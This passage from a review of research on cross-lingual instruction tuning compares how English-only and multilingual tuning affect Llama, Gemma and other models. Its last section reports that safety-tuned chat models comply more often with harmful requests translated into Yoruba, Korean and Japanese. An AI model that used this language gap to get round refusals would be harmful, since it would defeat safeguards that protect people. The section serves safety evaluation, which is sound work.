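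Chirkova and Nikoulina's *Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks* (2024) had already shown the importance of the learning rate in experiments on summarisation and question answering with older multilingual models. With a carefully chosen rate, ordinary full tuning did so well that specialised methods for improving transfer added only marginal gains.

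In *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, Li and Murray (2023) found that tuning on one language makes a model's internal representations of different languages more alike. This helps with classification, where the right label is the same in every language, but it makes the model more likely to write in the wrong language when generating text. They reduced accidental translation into the wrong language by 68% by adding a training penalty that discourages this similarity. Their explanation fits the Llama 2 results, but they did not test it on Llama 2.

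### More data, LoRA and model size

The LIMA examples were enough to produce a good English assistant, as Zhou and colleagues had found with a larger model, but the assistant did not work in other languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina got similar results with a reduced version of Dolly, so the quality of LIMA doesn't explain the failure. Changing the learning rate did not fix the problem.

They think small datasets cause severe overfitting to English. This is probably right, but every run had the same number of steps, so a model with fewer examples saw each of them more often, and this repetition may cause some of the damage that they attribute to size. Stopping the LIMA run early would help separate the two effects. In any case, the result complicates the superficial alignment hypothesis. A thousand examples may be enough to bring out an ability in English and still damage the same ability in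 Russian, where the LIMA model scored only 0.68 for helpfulness.

LoRA scored the same as full tuning on choice of language (1.87), but lower on helpfulness (1.14, down from 1.35) and factual accuracy (1.29, down from 1.46). In English, its scores barely dropped. Changing fewer parameters doesn't always weaken transfer, however. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (Snegha A, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with methods that keep the model's parameters fixed and learn a short series of vectors, which the model processes along with the request. With Llama 3.1 8B and English-only training data, these methods beat LoRA by up to 6% on a reading-comprehension test in many languages, and one of them learned only 1.23 million numbers. But the test is multiple-choice, so a model can't lose points by answering in English.

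The 13B version of Llama 2 scored higher for helpfulness than the 7B version outside English (1.35 against 1.19) and slightly lower in English (1.77 against 1.87), though the English difference may well be chance. The larger model was also better at staying in the right language outside English. Its helpfulness fell by 0.42 points from English to the other languages, compared with 0.68 for the smaller model.

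### Why the answers become less accurate

None of the changes that Chirkova and Nikoulina tried raised factual accuracy in the other languages above the main model's 1.46. TowerBase was the most promising because its extra pretraining covered ten languages. It stayed in the right language more often than Llama 2 7B and wrote a little more fluently, but the human graders found it no more accurate. In GPT-3.5's grading, which covered nearly four times as many requests, accuracy rose from 1.45 to 1.59. There is therefore stronger evidence that multilingual pretraining doesn't fully solve the problem than that it doesn't help. Adding machine translations of Dolly to the tuning data lowered the 13B model's accuracy outside English to 1.24.

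This may be partly because instruction tuning teaches few new facts in any language. A model that learned little about a subject from French text will not learn more about it from 15,000 English examples of how to answer.

Missing knowledge can't be the only cause, though. The main model explained the rules of sports popular in the United States well when asked in English, but often invented them in the other languages. The facts were in its parameters, but the model failed to use them when the question was in Portuguese. It isn't clear that more tuning data about how to answer, or slightly better fluency, would fix that.

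Factual accuracy also didn't track fluency across languages. Russian had the lowest fluency grade of the three (1.59), partly because the model made up words, but the highest grade for factual accuracy (1.63, against 1.43 in Portuguese and 1.33 in French). Different people graded each language, and some may have been stricter about facts. GPT-3.5 gave French and Russian the same accuracy grade.

Besides struggling with rhymes and calculations, the main model often failed to rewrite sentences or continue a pattern in the other languages, though it could list synonyms or words beginning with a given letter. The graders judged this model on the full set of requests, but the set covers 25 kinds of task, with only four or five requests for each in each language. The failures are useful as examples but too few to rank the tasks by difficulty.

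Tuning can also make a model surer of itself without making it more accurate. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and a Mistral model, then gave them a multiple-choice knowledge exam in 42 languages. They describe their tuning data as being in high-resource languages, so this is not strictly a test of English alone. A model's confidence here is the probability it assigns to the option it picks. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

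$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

where group b holds n_b of the N answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, tuning on a public dataset called OpenHermes raised average accuracy from 43.1% to 43.9%, while the error rose from 0.023 to 0.071. Gemma 2 2B gained more accuracy, going from 32.6% to 37.2%, but its error jumped from 0.051 to 0.317. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 69% on an exam where it got 37% right. In Yoruba, a Nigerian language absent from the tuning data, confidence rose and accuracy did not change.

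Huang and colleagues largely fixed this overconfidence with label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct token a probability of slightly over 90% instead of 100%. Gemma's calibration error fell to 0.044, with almost no change in accuracy. A developer can reduce overconfidence this way without any data in the affected languages, but the wrong answers remain. The measurements are of probabilities on exam questions, so they don't show that the models sound more certain when they write an answer in Yoruba.

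### Following extra instructions

Chirkova and Nikoulina added eleven kinds of demand to their requests, one at a time. On average, the main model met the demand 62% of the time in English and 65% of the time in Russian.

| Added demand | Met in English | Met in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in a few sentences | 80% | 90% |
| List a given number of options | 66% | 83% |
| Answer in another language | 47% | 79% |
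| Write in a scientific style | 92% | 92% |
| Answer a follow-up question too | 93% | 86% |
| Format the answer as a web page | 57% | 14% |

Russian scores higher only because of the instruction to answer in another language. Without that instruction, the averages are 63.7% and 63.9%. The model complied less than half the time when asked in English to answer in French, Portuguese or Russian, but it usually complied when asked in Russian to answer in French, Portuguese or German. English-only tuning had given it thousands of examples of answering English requests in English, but none of answering Russian requests in Russian.

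The model met requirements on the form of its answers about equally well in both languages, but its answers to the same requests were less helpful in Russian, scoring 1.31 against 1.49. Likewise, in the main experiment, the language and form of the answers carried over better than their accuracy.

### Does the result hold for Llama 3 and Gemma?

Chirkova and Nikoulina acknowledge that they tested only languages with plenty of text available. Later experiments on Llama 3 covered more languages, and the results were less encouraging.

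In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) tuned all parameters of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 10,000 English examples, with the same learning rate of 1e-5. GPT-4o rated answers to 200 requests per language on a scale of 1 to 5, and any answer in the wrong language got a 1. In a separate run, the researchers tuned the model on English mathematics problems.

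Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, tested Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B, which they describe as having had no multilingual instruction tuning. They counted the answers in which every line was in the language of the request.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, rating out of 5 | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics problems solved | Llama 3 8B chat, answers wholly in the right language |
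|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.05 | 58% | 99.5% |
| Spanish | 3.38 | 19% | 73% |
| French | 3.13 | 16% | 59% |
| Portuguese | 2.70 | 20% | 71% |
| Chinese | 2.21 | 17% | 19% |
| Japanese | 1.71 | 5% | 14% |
| Korean | 1.54 | 12% | 23% |
| Arabic | 1.44 | 2% | 33% |

Subtracting the minimum score of 1 from the ratings allows a comparison with the Llama 2 grades. On this measure, Llama 3.1 keeps 78% of its English rating in Spanish, 70% in French and 56% in Portuguese, while Llama 2 13B kept 76% of its helpfulness across its three languages. The scales and judges differ, and the Llama 2 grade ignores wrong-language answers, but the Spanish and French figures are roughly comparable to the Llama 2 figure. In Arabic, Llama 3.1 keeps only 14%. The rating penalises both bad answers and answers in the wrong language, so it is unclear how much of that loss comes from answering Arabic requests in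 English.

Nie and colleagues' results suggest that a large part of the problem is the model answering in the wrong language. Across their 14 languages other than English, the chat model answered wholly in the right language only 32% of the time, mostly switching to English when it failed. The rate for German was 19%. German scored below French partly because of the prompts used. The German prompts came from a single collection, with tasks such as writing a 500-word essay, while the French ones came from several.

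Correcting one token is often enough to keep the model in the right language. Nie and colleagues replaced the first token in the wrong language with the one chosen by a multilingually tuned version of the same model, then let the original model continue. The Russian score rose from 28% to 79% and the German score from 19% to 60%. The original model could write Russian but often didn't start or continue in Russian without help.

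Llama 2 13B stayed in Russian far more reliably than the Llama 3 chat model, scoring 1.77 out of 2, despite seeing much less non-English text in pretraining. The most likely reason is that the two were tuned differently. Chirkova and Nikoulina stopped tuning after 1,000 steps and checked the model in Russian, while Meta built the Llama 3 chat model for use in English. But the models, prompts and scoring also differ, so only an experiment that tunes Llama 3 for different lengths of time could confirm this.

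The evidence for Gemma is more limited. Tuning can raise Gemma 2 2B's average accuracy across languages on Huang and colleagues' exam, but the exam doesn't test whether the model would answer an open request in the right language.

English-only tuning carries over to other languages much better when the base model was pretrained in many languages. Shimabucoro and colleagues gave the same English examples to two base models from Cohere's multilingual Aya 23 family. The smaller one, about the size of Llama 3.1 8B, had an English rating similar to Llama's (4.19) but averaged 3.56 in the seven other languages, compared with 2.30 for Llama. The 35B model averaged 4.22 in those languages, close to its English rating of 4.58. Size made an even greater difference in mathematics, where the smaller Aya model solved 1% of the Arabic problems after English-only tuning and the larger one solved 60%.

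Even on newer models, tuning on English data is rarely the best choice for non-English users. *Multi-SFT* (2026) compares a tuning set in five European languages with the English sources behind it, across nine models and 13 benchmarks. The multilingual set gave better results in other languages and largely preserved performance in English. The English sources also contained answers written by closed commercial models, which the multilingual set left out, so language was not the only difference.

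## Adding instructions in other languages

English-only tuning can work on Llama 2, but it is fragile. The obvious safeguard is to add requests and answers in other languages. Nobody can collect good examples in every language users might write in, so it matters how few are enough.

### Replacing 200 English conversations at a time

Kew and colleagues started with 3,200 English conversations from OpenAssistant, a collection in which crowdworkers played both the user and the assistant. They replaced 200 of these with Spanish conversations, then another 200 with Russian ones, and so on for German, Chinese and French. The total stayed at 3,200, so a model tuned in more languages was not trained on more data.

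| Languages in the tuning data | English conversations | Other conversations | Share not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 3,200 | 0 | 0% |
| Spanish added | 3,000 | 200 | 6.25% |
| Russian added | 2,800 | 400 | 12.5% |
| German added | 2,600 | 600 | 18.75% |
| Chinese added | 2,400 | 800 | 25% |
| French added | 2,200 | 1,000 | 31.25% |

They tuned Llama 2 7B on each of these six sets with LoRA, which took about eight hours per run on two consumer graphics cards. For comparison, they tuned it on the full set of 9,846 conversations in more than 30 languages. They then tested the models on five tasks in up to 19 languages. None of the tasks involves harmful requests, so the results don't show whether refusals carry over in the same way.

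Only the last three of the six sets include German conversations, and none includes Finnish. If a model needed examples in a language to follow requests in that language, German answers would improve only once German was added, and Finnish answers would stay poor throughout.

In open conversation, helpfulness rose significantly once the instruction data included Spanish, both in languages with a few billion tokens in Llama 2's pretraining data and in those with a few hundred million. Scores typically levelled off once Russian was included too, and adding the tested language usually brought no further significant gain. English answers remained as helpful even with almost a third fewer English conversations in the instruction data.

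Two hundred Spanish conversations can improve answers in Finnish, probably because they contradict the rule "always answer in English", which is consistent with English-only data. A model could still learn a narrow exception for Spanish, but after pretraining the general rule of answering in the language of the request is probably easier to learn. Kew and colleagues give a similar explanation. They keep the superficial alignment hypothesis and add that a little multilingual data teaches the model a simple mapping from the language of the request to that of the answer.

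Their scoring makes it hard to tell how much the answers improved in other ways. Because wrong-language answers got the lowest score, a model that switched from English to German would have gained several points even if its advice was no better. The jump at two languages probably reflects answering in the right language more than better content.

### The gains depend on the task

Sentence simplification showed the same pattern when the whole prompt was in the tested language. Adding a second tuning language produced the biggest gain, and scores generally levelled off by the third. When the instruction was in English and only the sentence was in another language, such as German, scores tended to rise as tuning languages were added but never reached those for prompts written entirely in the tested language. Such mixed prompts give the model conflicting cues about which language to use. A developer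 whose application adds English instructions to users' text may therefore gain more by translating those instructions than by adding tuning data.

German and Chinese improved only marginally on the reading-comprehension test, where the model had to copy a name or number from a passage. Models tuned on conversations also tend to answer in full sentences, which the test counts as wrong unless they begin with the answer. Neither the XNLI test described earlier nor a commonsense test with five options and single-letter answers showed a consistent gain outside English. The gains therefore appear mainly where the model answers freely and has to choose which language to use.

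### Controls for content and quantity

The Spanish conversations were not translations of the English ones they replaced, so they also added new subject matter. To test whether this caused the improvement, Kew and colleagues repeated the experiment with machine translations of conversations from the English set. Helpfulness did not differ significantly from the first experiment, so more varied content doesn't explain the gain. Translated examples were about as useful as those people had written in the language. Kew and colleagues caution that all OpenAssistant contributors followed the same guidelines, so the original conversations may not have varied much in the kinds of task either.

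Because the number of non-English examples also grew with the number of languages, Kew and colleagues tested the two separately. When they spread a fixed total of 400 non-English conversations over more and more languages, helpfulness rose consistently with each added language. When they instead fixed the languages and added more conversations, scores tended to stay lower and improved less. This suggests that a developer limited to 400 non-English examples should spread them over several languages.

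The second control is less clear than the first because the paper describes it in two ways. The fixed languages are English and Spanish in the text, but English, Spanish and Russian in the chart's caption. If Russian was included, the model already had the three languages at which scores levelled off in the main experiment, so extra examples had little left to improve. The steady rise in the first control also fits poorly with a plateau at three languages. The evidence for the jump from one language to two is much stronger than the evidence that three are enough.

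Kew and colleagues averaged three runs, but they only regenerated the answers and didn't retrain the models. The error bars therefore leave out chance variation from training, and small differences between neighbouring datasets could disappear if they trained the models again.

### Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Falcon 7B

Llama 2 70B was often as helpful in languages with moderate or large amounts of pretraining text as it was in English. Tuning on English alone still gave much worse results, but in most languages adding Spanish was enough for the 70B model to reach its plateau, while the 7B model typically needed Russian as well.

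Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B in most languages other than English, and better in Vietnamese, Greek and Hindi, with roughly a ninth of the parameters. Adding a second tuning language again brought the big improvement, and scores typically levelled off after that. Llama 3 was trained on over seven times as much text as Llama 2, and its tokenizer has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000, so it can usually split non-English words into fewer pieces. Kew and colleagues expected both changes to help outside English, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

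Falcon 7B, from a different developer, was trained on an even larger share of English. About 96% of the documents in a sample of its main web corpus are in English. Yet it already answered well in French after English-only tuning, perhaps because its developers added a separate web corpus with a European focus. In Spanish, German and Chinese it performed about as well as Llama 2 7B. In all the other languages, many of its answers received the lowest score, whatever the tuning data.

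Kew and colleagues conclude that tuning on two or three languages is "necessary and sufficient" in all four models. But Falcon did not need that many for French, and it failed in most other languages even with them. This shows that two or three are sufficient only for languages that the model learned in pretraining.

### Forty examples on a multilingual model

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* that even fewer examples can help. But they used Google's PaLM 2, which was trained on text in hundreds of languages, so their numbers don't apply directly to Llama 2.

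They machine-translated 4,640 English requests and answers into 11 languages, so that the content was the same in each. They then compared every tuned model with a model tuned entirely in the tested language. A larger version of PaLM 2 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and an answer won only if the judge preferred it both times:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{all requests}}$$

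A score of 50 in Hindi, for example, means that a model is as good in Hindi as one tuned only on Hindi. The judge agreed with native speakers 75% to 79.5% of the time in the four languages checked, slightly less often than two native speakers agreed with each other.

Replacing about 1% of the English data with 40 examples in the 11 other languages, fewer than four per language, substantially improved the scores outside English. Another experiment used only five languages besides English, and answers also improved in the six languages that had no examples. A third experiment divided the data equally among one to six languages. The average score in the remaining languages rose to almost 50 with three or four languages in the data, then levelled off.

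This resembles the result on Llama 2, but the cause must be at least partly different. Shaham and colleagues checked 240 answers from PaLM 2 models tuned on one language and prompted in another, and 239 were in the language of the prompt. The extra examples must therefore have improved the answers in some other way. That may also have happened on Llama 2, but Kew and colleagues' helpfulness score can't separate such improvements from the effect of answering in the right language.

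Shaham and colleagues also looked for features that make a language useful for tuning. When they tuned models on one language at a time, English, Italian and Spanish gave the best average results across languages. Among seven Slavic languages, similarity between the tuning language and the target language made no clear difference. Slovak speakers can largely understand Czech, but Slovak examples helped with Czech less than examples in the other five Slavic languages did. The amount of pretraining text in a language was only weakly correlated with its usefulness for tuning (0.22). A developer choosing a second language can probably give more weight to the quality of the available examples than to how closely the language is related to the target language, though nobody has repeated these comparisons on Llama or Gemma.

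### Is it worth covering more languages?

A model that follows requests in Russian after tuning on Spanish may still improve with Russian examples. In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024) compared tuning on one language with tuning on several. They machine-translated Alpaca, a set of 52,000 English requests and answers, into eight languages. They then tuned a separate model for each language, one model on all nine versions, and one on a random sample of the mixture no larger than the English set, or about 5,800 examples per language.

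They tested the models on 50 requests that native speakers had translated. GPT-3.5 gave each answer up to three points, and answers in the wrong language got none, so the maximum was 150. These are the results for the 7B version of the original LLaMA, tuned with LoRA:

| Language | One model, all the data | One model, sample of the data | Separate model per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 138 | 129.5 | 133.5 |
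| Spanish | 140.5 | 131.5 | 127 |
| French | 137 | 127.5 | 134 |
| Bulgarian | 119.5 | 111.5 | 120.5 |
| Russian | 129 | 116 | 138 |
| Chinese | 95 | 85 | 118.5 |

The sample requires a ninth as much training as the full mixture and keeps roughly 90% to 94% of its score, which makes it a good choice for a developer with a small budget. The separate Chinese model is much better than either mixture, however, so a developer who cares about only one language distant from English may get better results by tuning on that language alone.

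Across five base models and six languages, Chen and colleagues count two cases out of 30 in which separate tuning was ahead, both with LLaMA. Their chart also shows separate tuning ahead in English on BLOOM, a multilingual model (122 against 113), so the count overstates the advantage of mixing. That advantage also seems to depend on LoRA. When they tuned all parameters of the 7B version of BLOOM, separate models generally did better.

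Ji and Chen (2024), in *Lucky 52*, tuned the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM on 1 to 52 languages. They began with English and Chinese and added the others one at a time in alphabetical order. They tested each model on choosing the likely cause or effect of an event, choosing the ending of a story, and working out what a pronoun refers to.

No single number of tuning languages was best. On the first two tests, average accuracy rose slightly as the number of languages grew, but it fluctuated often and fell sharply when Korean was added. On the pronoun test, the tuned models did worse than the base model. On the cause-and-effect test, the number of tuning languages correlated positively with accuracy in Italian (0.63) and Swahili (0.54), but negatively in Vietnamese (−0.46) and Tamil (−0.80).

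Differences in study design explain most of the conflict that Ji and Chen see between earlier research and their own gains from tuning on more than a handful of languages. They used tests in which the model chooses among given answers, and Kew and colleagues saw no benefit on such tests from adding languages. Each added language also brought another 67,000 examples, so the largest dataset had about 3.4 million, and the number of examples per training step grew from 256 to 1,280. The improvement could therefore come from more data rather than more languages. Some of it came from teaching BLOOM languages missing from its pretraining, such as Thai and Burmese, where accuracy rose as soon as the tuning data included the language. Ji and Chen are right, though, that the number of languages needed to trigger transfer may differ from the number that gives the best results.

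### Is a second language necessary?

Chirkova and Nikoulina's Llama 2 models usually answered in the right language after tuning on English alone, which Kew and colleagues' results would suggest is impossible. Both teams started from Llama 2, but they trained it very differently:

| | Kew and colleagues | Chirkova and Nikoulina, main model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 2 7B and 70B | Llama 2 13B |
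| English examples | 3,200 | 15,000 |
| Parameters tuned | LoRA | All |
| Learning rate | 1e-5 | 1e-5 |
| Steps | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Text per step | 64 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Text processed in total | Up to 131 million tokens | 4 million tokens |

The learning rate alone probably doesn't explain this. The two rates are the same, and LoRA tolerates a higher rate than full tuning, so each step of Kew and colleagues' LoRA training should, if anything, have disturbed the model less.

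Repetition is a more likely explanation. The model processed 128,000 sequences (2,000 steps of 64), so if each conversation filled one sequence, it went through the 3,200 conversations about 40 times. Chirkova and Nikoulina's 4 million tokens come to about 270 for each of their 15,000 examples, so their model probably saw a typical example only once or a few times. Forty passes over English-only answers give a model far more opportunity to learn to always answer in English. Including a few Spanish conversations would prevent this, however often the model saw them.

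This explanation is an inference from the published settings, and no experiment has tested it separately. Chirkova and Nikoulina's failures with small datasets support it, since those runs also repeated each example more often. Chen and colleagues' work on BLOOM supports it too. In Bengali and Norwegian, which were missing from the tuning data, they got better results from the small multilingual sample than from the full mixture, which took nine times as much training. They concluded that developers should avoid overfitting to the tuning languages.

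Other results show that repetition can't be the whole explanation. Shaham and colleagues also trained for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 1e-5, with 128 examples per step, or almost 60 passes over their data. Their models nearly always answered in the language of the prompt, although the version they kept, which scored best on held-out examples, may have come from earlier in the run. Falcon also kept its French under the same training that made Llama 2 fail. Extensive pretraining in a language seems to protect against the damage.

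A large English dataset doesn't guarantee success either. With all 52,000 English Alpaca examples, Chen and colleagues' BLOOM models still scored very low in Russian and Bulgarian. The Russian result is unsurprising because BLOOM had not learned Russian in pretraining. Chinese is a better test because BLOOM had learned it, and there the English-tuned model did badly with LoRA but was not far behind with full tuning. Kew and colleagues also used LoRA, so the tuning method may have contributed to their result. However, in Chirkova and Nikoulina's experiment, LoRA models chose the right language as often as fully tuned ones.

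A direct test would be to tune Llama 2 on 3,200 and on 15,000 English examples, for one pass and for forty, with both LoRA and full tuning, and measure how often each resulting model answers in the language of the prompt. At the 7B size, the LoRA runs would take only a few days on the hardware Kew and colleagues used.

For now, instructions in other languages can't be called necessary, because English-only tuning can produce a model that answers in those languages. However, a developer has to find the right settings and check them in those languages. Including 200 Spanish conversations achieved much the same result without that search and did not harm English, so it is worth doing.

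### Languages that the model barely knows

Tuning Llama 2 in more languages did little to improve its Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, the languages in which it wrote the convincing-looking nonsense described earlier. Even after tuning on the full set of conversations in over 30 languages, the 7B model answered in Icelandic but made no sense. Llama 3 writes much better Greek and Hindi, which suggests that such languages need more pretraining rather than more instructions.

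Kuulmets, Purason and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Llama a New Language Through Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer*, tested this on Estonian, which makes up less than 0.005% of Llama 2's pretraining data, or at most about 100 million tokens. They continued pretraining Llama 2 7B on up to 5 billion tokens, three quarters of them Estonian and the rest English to preserve the model's English ability. They then tuned it on 52,000 English instructions and 52,000 Estonian ones written by GPT-3.5.

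Performance on every Estonian task improved as the extra pretraining increased from none to 1 billion and then 5 billion tokens. Performance in English fell slightly. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, dropped from 45.8% to 42.6%, and the average loss over five English tests was 1.2 points. Scores fell more on tests of factual knowledge than on tests of commonsense reasoning.

A cheaper remedy is to train the model to translate. Kuulmets and colleagues first tuned some models on about a million pairs of English and Estonian sentences, mostly translating into Estonian, and then on the general instructions. Without extra pretraining, this step significantly improved question answering, translation and the correction of grammar. After 5 billion tokens of pretraining, it was no longer a general benefit:

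| Tuning after 5 billion tokens of extra pretraining | Commonsense reasoning | Question answering | English–Estonian translation (BLEU) | Grammar correction (F0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Estonian instructions | 63.6% | 81% | 22.5 | 56.6 |
| Translation first, then the same instructions | 59.2% | 73% | 25.0 | 59.4 |
| The same instructions plus better English ones | 66.4% | 82% | 23.1 | 59.4 |
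| The same, plus better English ones and a few good translations | 66.4% | 84% | 22.6 | 60.3 |

BLEU measures the overlap between a translation and a reference, and F0.5 rewards a model for finding errors without changing correct text. The translation step still helped with these closely related tasks but apparently harmed reasoning and question answering. The question-answering figures come from only 100 questions, so differences of two or three points may well be due to chance.

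More surprisingly, adding high-quality English instructions improved every Estonian score, so better English examples can help once the base model knows some Estonian. The new English data included conversations with several turns, and in five trial conversations the final model could keep track of earlier turns in Estonian, although it had never been trained on an Estonian conversation. It also made grammatical mistakes and used phrases that sounded like translations from English. On the commonsense test it scored 80.6% in English, over 14 points more than in Estonian, so it could not use all its reasoning ability in the new language.

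### Teaching the choice of language directly

Many languages don't have billions of tokens of clean text. In *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get more out of a few thousand translated instructions. Their method adapts DPO, a form of preference training that works directly on chosen and rejected answers.

They took 6,400 English requests and answers from OpenAssistant and machine-translated them into a target language such as Swahili. For each Swahili request, the Swahili answer is the chosen one and the English original is the rejected one. For the English version of the request, they reversed the roles. The two answers have the same content apart from translation errors, so the preference concerns only the language. The training loss for a model is

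$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$$

The first term is the usual error in predicting the Swahili answers, and λ sets its weight. The second term is the preference loss. For a Swahili request x with a Swahili answer y_sw and an English answer y_en, it is −log σ(z), where

$$z = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_{sw}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{sw}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{en}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{en}\mid x)}\right)$$

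Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability a fixed reference copy gives to it, and β controls the strength of the preference. Training lowers the loss by making the Swahili answer more likely relative to the English one. A matching term for English requests makes the English answer more likely relative to the Swahili one, which helps preserve English. Lee and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different positions in the text.

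The baseline was ordinary instruction tuning on the same 12,800 English and translated examples. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, taking into account whether they were in the right language. A win rate of 50% would mean the methods were equally good. The last two columns show accuracy on Belebele, a four-option reading-comprehension test where guessing gives 25%.

| Language | Win rate, Llama 2 7B | Win rate, Llama 3 8B | Belebele, Llama 3 8B, ordinary tuning | Belebele, Llama 3 8B, new method |
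|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 61.1% | 70.4% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| German | 59.5% | 54.6% | 62.9% | 64.1% |
| Korean | 53.8% | 77.8% | 46.7% | 57.7% |
| Indonesian | 55.8% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 58.7% |
| Swahili | 65.0% | 83.0% | 42.0% | 42.6% |
| Yoruba | 67.1% | 64.0% | 29.6% | 29.8% |

The method beat ordinary tuning in every language on both Llama models, and it also won in English each time. Preference data alone doesn't explain the advantage. When Lee and colleagues followed ordinary tuning with standard DPO, the win rate in Swahili on Llama 3 was only 65.4%.

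The new method also needed less data than ordinary tuning. It matched the results of ordinary tuning on 6,400 Swahili pairs using about 1,600 pairs on Llama 2 and about 400 on Llama 3. That reduction could help substantially with languages that have no native instruction data, although the method still requires a usable translation system.

Adding instructions in other languages improved understanding much less than it improved win rates. In Swahili, Llama 3 won 83% of the comparisons with the baseline but gained only 0.6 points in reading comprehension, well within the margin of error. The model most likely learned to answer in Swahili more reliably and to make better use of the Swahili it already knew. Korean is the exception, with a gain of 11 points on Belebele. A win rate only measures how often an answer beats the baseline, so a winning answer may still be poor.

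Ordinary tuning on equal amounts of English and Swahili sometimes led to lower scores than tuning on one language alone. On a translated version of MMLU, Llama 3 8B scored 29.1% in Swahili after tuning on Swahili alone and 27.6% after tuning on both languages. Its English score was 49.1% after English-only tuning and 44.5% after tuning on both. With the new method, it scored 33.4% in Swahili and 55.8% in English. Lee and colleagues ran each of these tests only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain. But given the drop in English, Kew and colleagues' finding of no harm to English may not hold when half the examples are in a language the model handles poorly.

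For Swahili, updating only the attention layers of Llama 2 also worked less well than updating all parameters, which won about 70% of comparisons between the two. In Chinese and Korean, the attention-only version was slightly ahead. A model that has to learn more of the language probably needs to change more of its parameters. In Yoruba, where Llama 3 stayed within five points of chance on Belebele, neither form of tuning is likely to make up for the missing pretraining. Lee and colleagues did not try their method after the kind of continued pretraining that worked for Estonian, which would be the natural next experiment.

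## Do released Llama and Gemma models refuse harmful requests in other languages?

The tuning experiments above measured how helpful the answers were and barely tested refusal. Most evidence on refusal comes from tests of Meta's and Google's released chat models. These models refuse nearly as reliably in the larger European languages as in English, but much less reliably in languages such as Yoruba and Somali. As with Llama 2-Chat, a refusal in German could come from German training examples, so the tests are better evidence of how the models behave in each language than of what carried over from English.

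### 572 harmful requests in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They translated the models' answers back into English and used the classifier WildGuard to label each one as refusal or compliance. The table gives the compliance rates and marks the languages Meta officially supports in Llama 3.1, which are English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai.

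| Language | On Meta's list for Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| French | Yes | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | Yes | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Italian | Yes | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | No | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| German | Yes | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | No | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | No | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Polish | No | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| Thai | Yes | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | No | 11.9% | 3.1% |
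| Japanese | No | 25.0% | 5.4% |
| Korean | No | 29.2% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | No | 82.9% | 56.6% |

Llama complied with about 11 of the requests in English, 20 in German and 167 in Korean. The difference between English and German could be due to chance.

Llama refuses harmful requests more often in the languages Meta lists as supported. Its compliance rate averages 4.2% in the five supported languages other than English and 21.4% in the eight unsupported ones, or 12.6% without Yoruba. This is only a correlation across 14 languages. Most of the supported languages are European and have plenty of text, and Meta may have chosen languages that the model already handled well. The pattern also has exceptions, since Llama refuses well in Dutch and Russian, which are unsupported, and worse in Thai, which is supported.

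Gemma 2 gives a stronger reason to doubt that official support explains the pattern. Vij and colleagues note that one of the two models in their joint exercise, Gemma 2 and Mistral Large, officially lists only English. That must be Gemma, since Mistral advertises its model as multilingual. Yet Gemma 2 9B complied less often than Llama in 13 of the 14 languages, including German and Thai. The order of the languages by compliance is also nearly the same for Gemma and Llama, with a rank correlation of about 0.86. Meta's list of supported languages applies only to Llama, so something else must be affecting both models, which could be the amount of text on the web, the quality of the translations or the behaviour of the classifier.

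Japanese and Korean stand out because neither is short of text. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which Wang and colleagues also tested, had similarly high compliance rates in them (22.2% and 23.4%), above its 14.9% in Chinese. Part of the reason may be that the classifier, WildGuard, missed some refusals. Reviewers in the joint exercise found that refusals in Japanese and Korean tended to avoid a direct "no", and the judge in that exercise missed many of the Japanese ones. If Llama had refused every Japanese request and WildGuard had missed one refusal in four, the measured compliance rate would have been 25%. But the reviewers also described French refusals as indirect, and Llama's French rate is only 2.3%, so indirectness can't be the whole explanation.

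The Yoruba figures have a different problem, because WildGuard had to label each answer as refusal or compliance, with no category for nonsense. An answer that rambled in broken Yoruba without declining would probably count as compliance. The 82.9% compliance rate is good evidence that Llama rarely gives a recognisable refusal in Yoruba, but it doesn't show that Llama gave usable help with that share of harmful requests.

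### Somali answers with a third label

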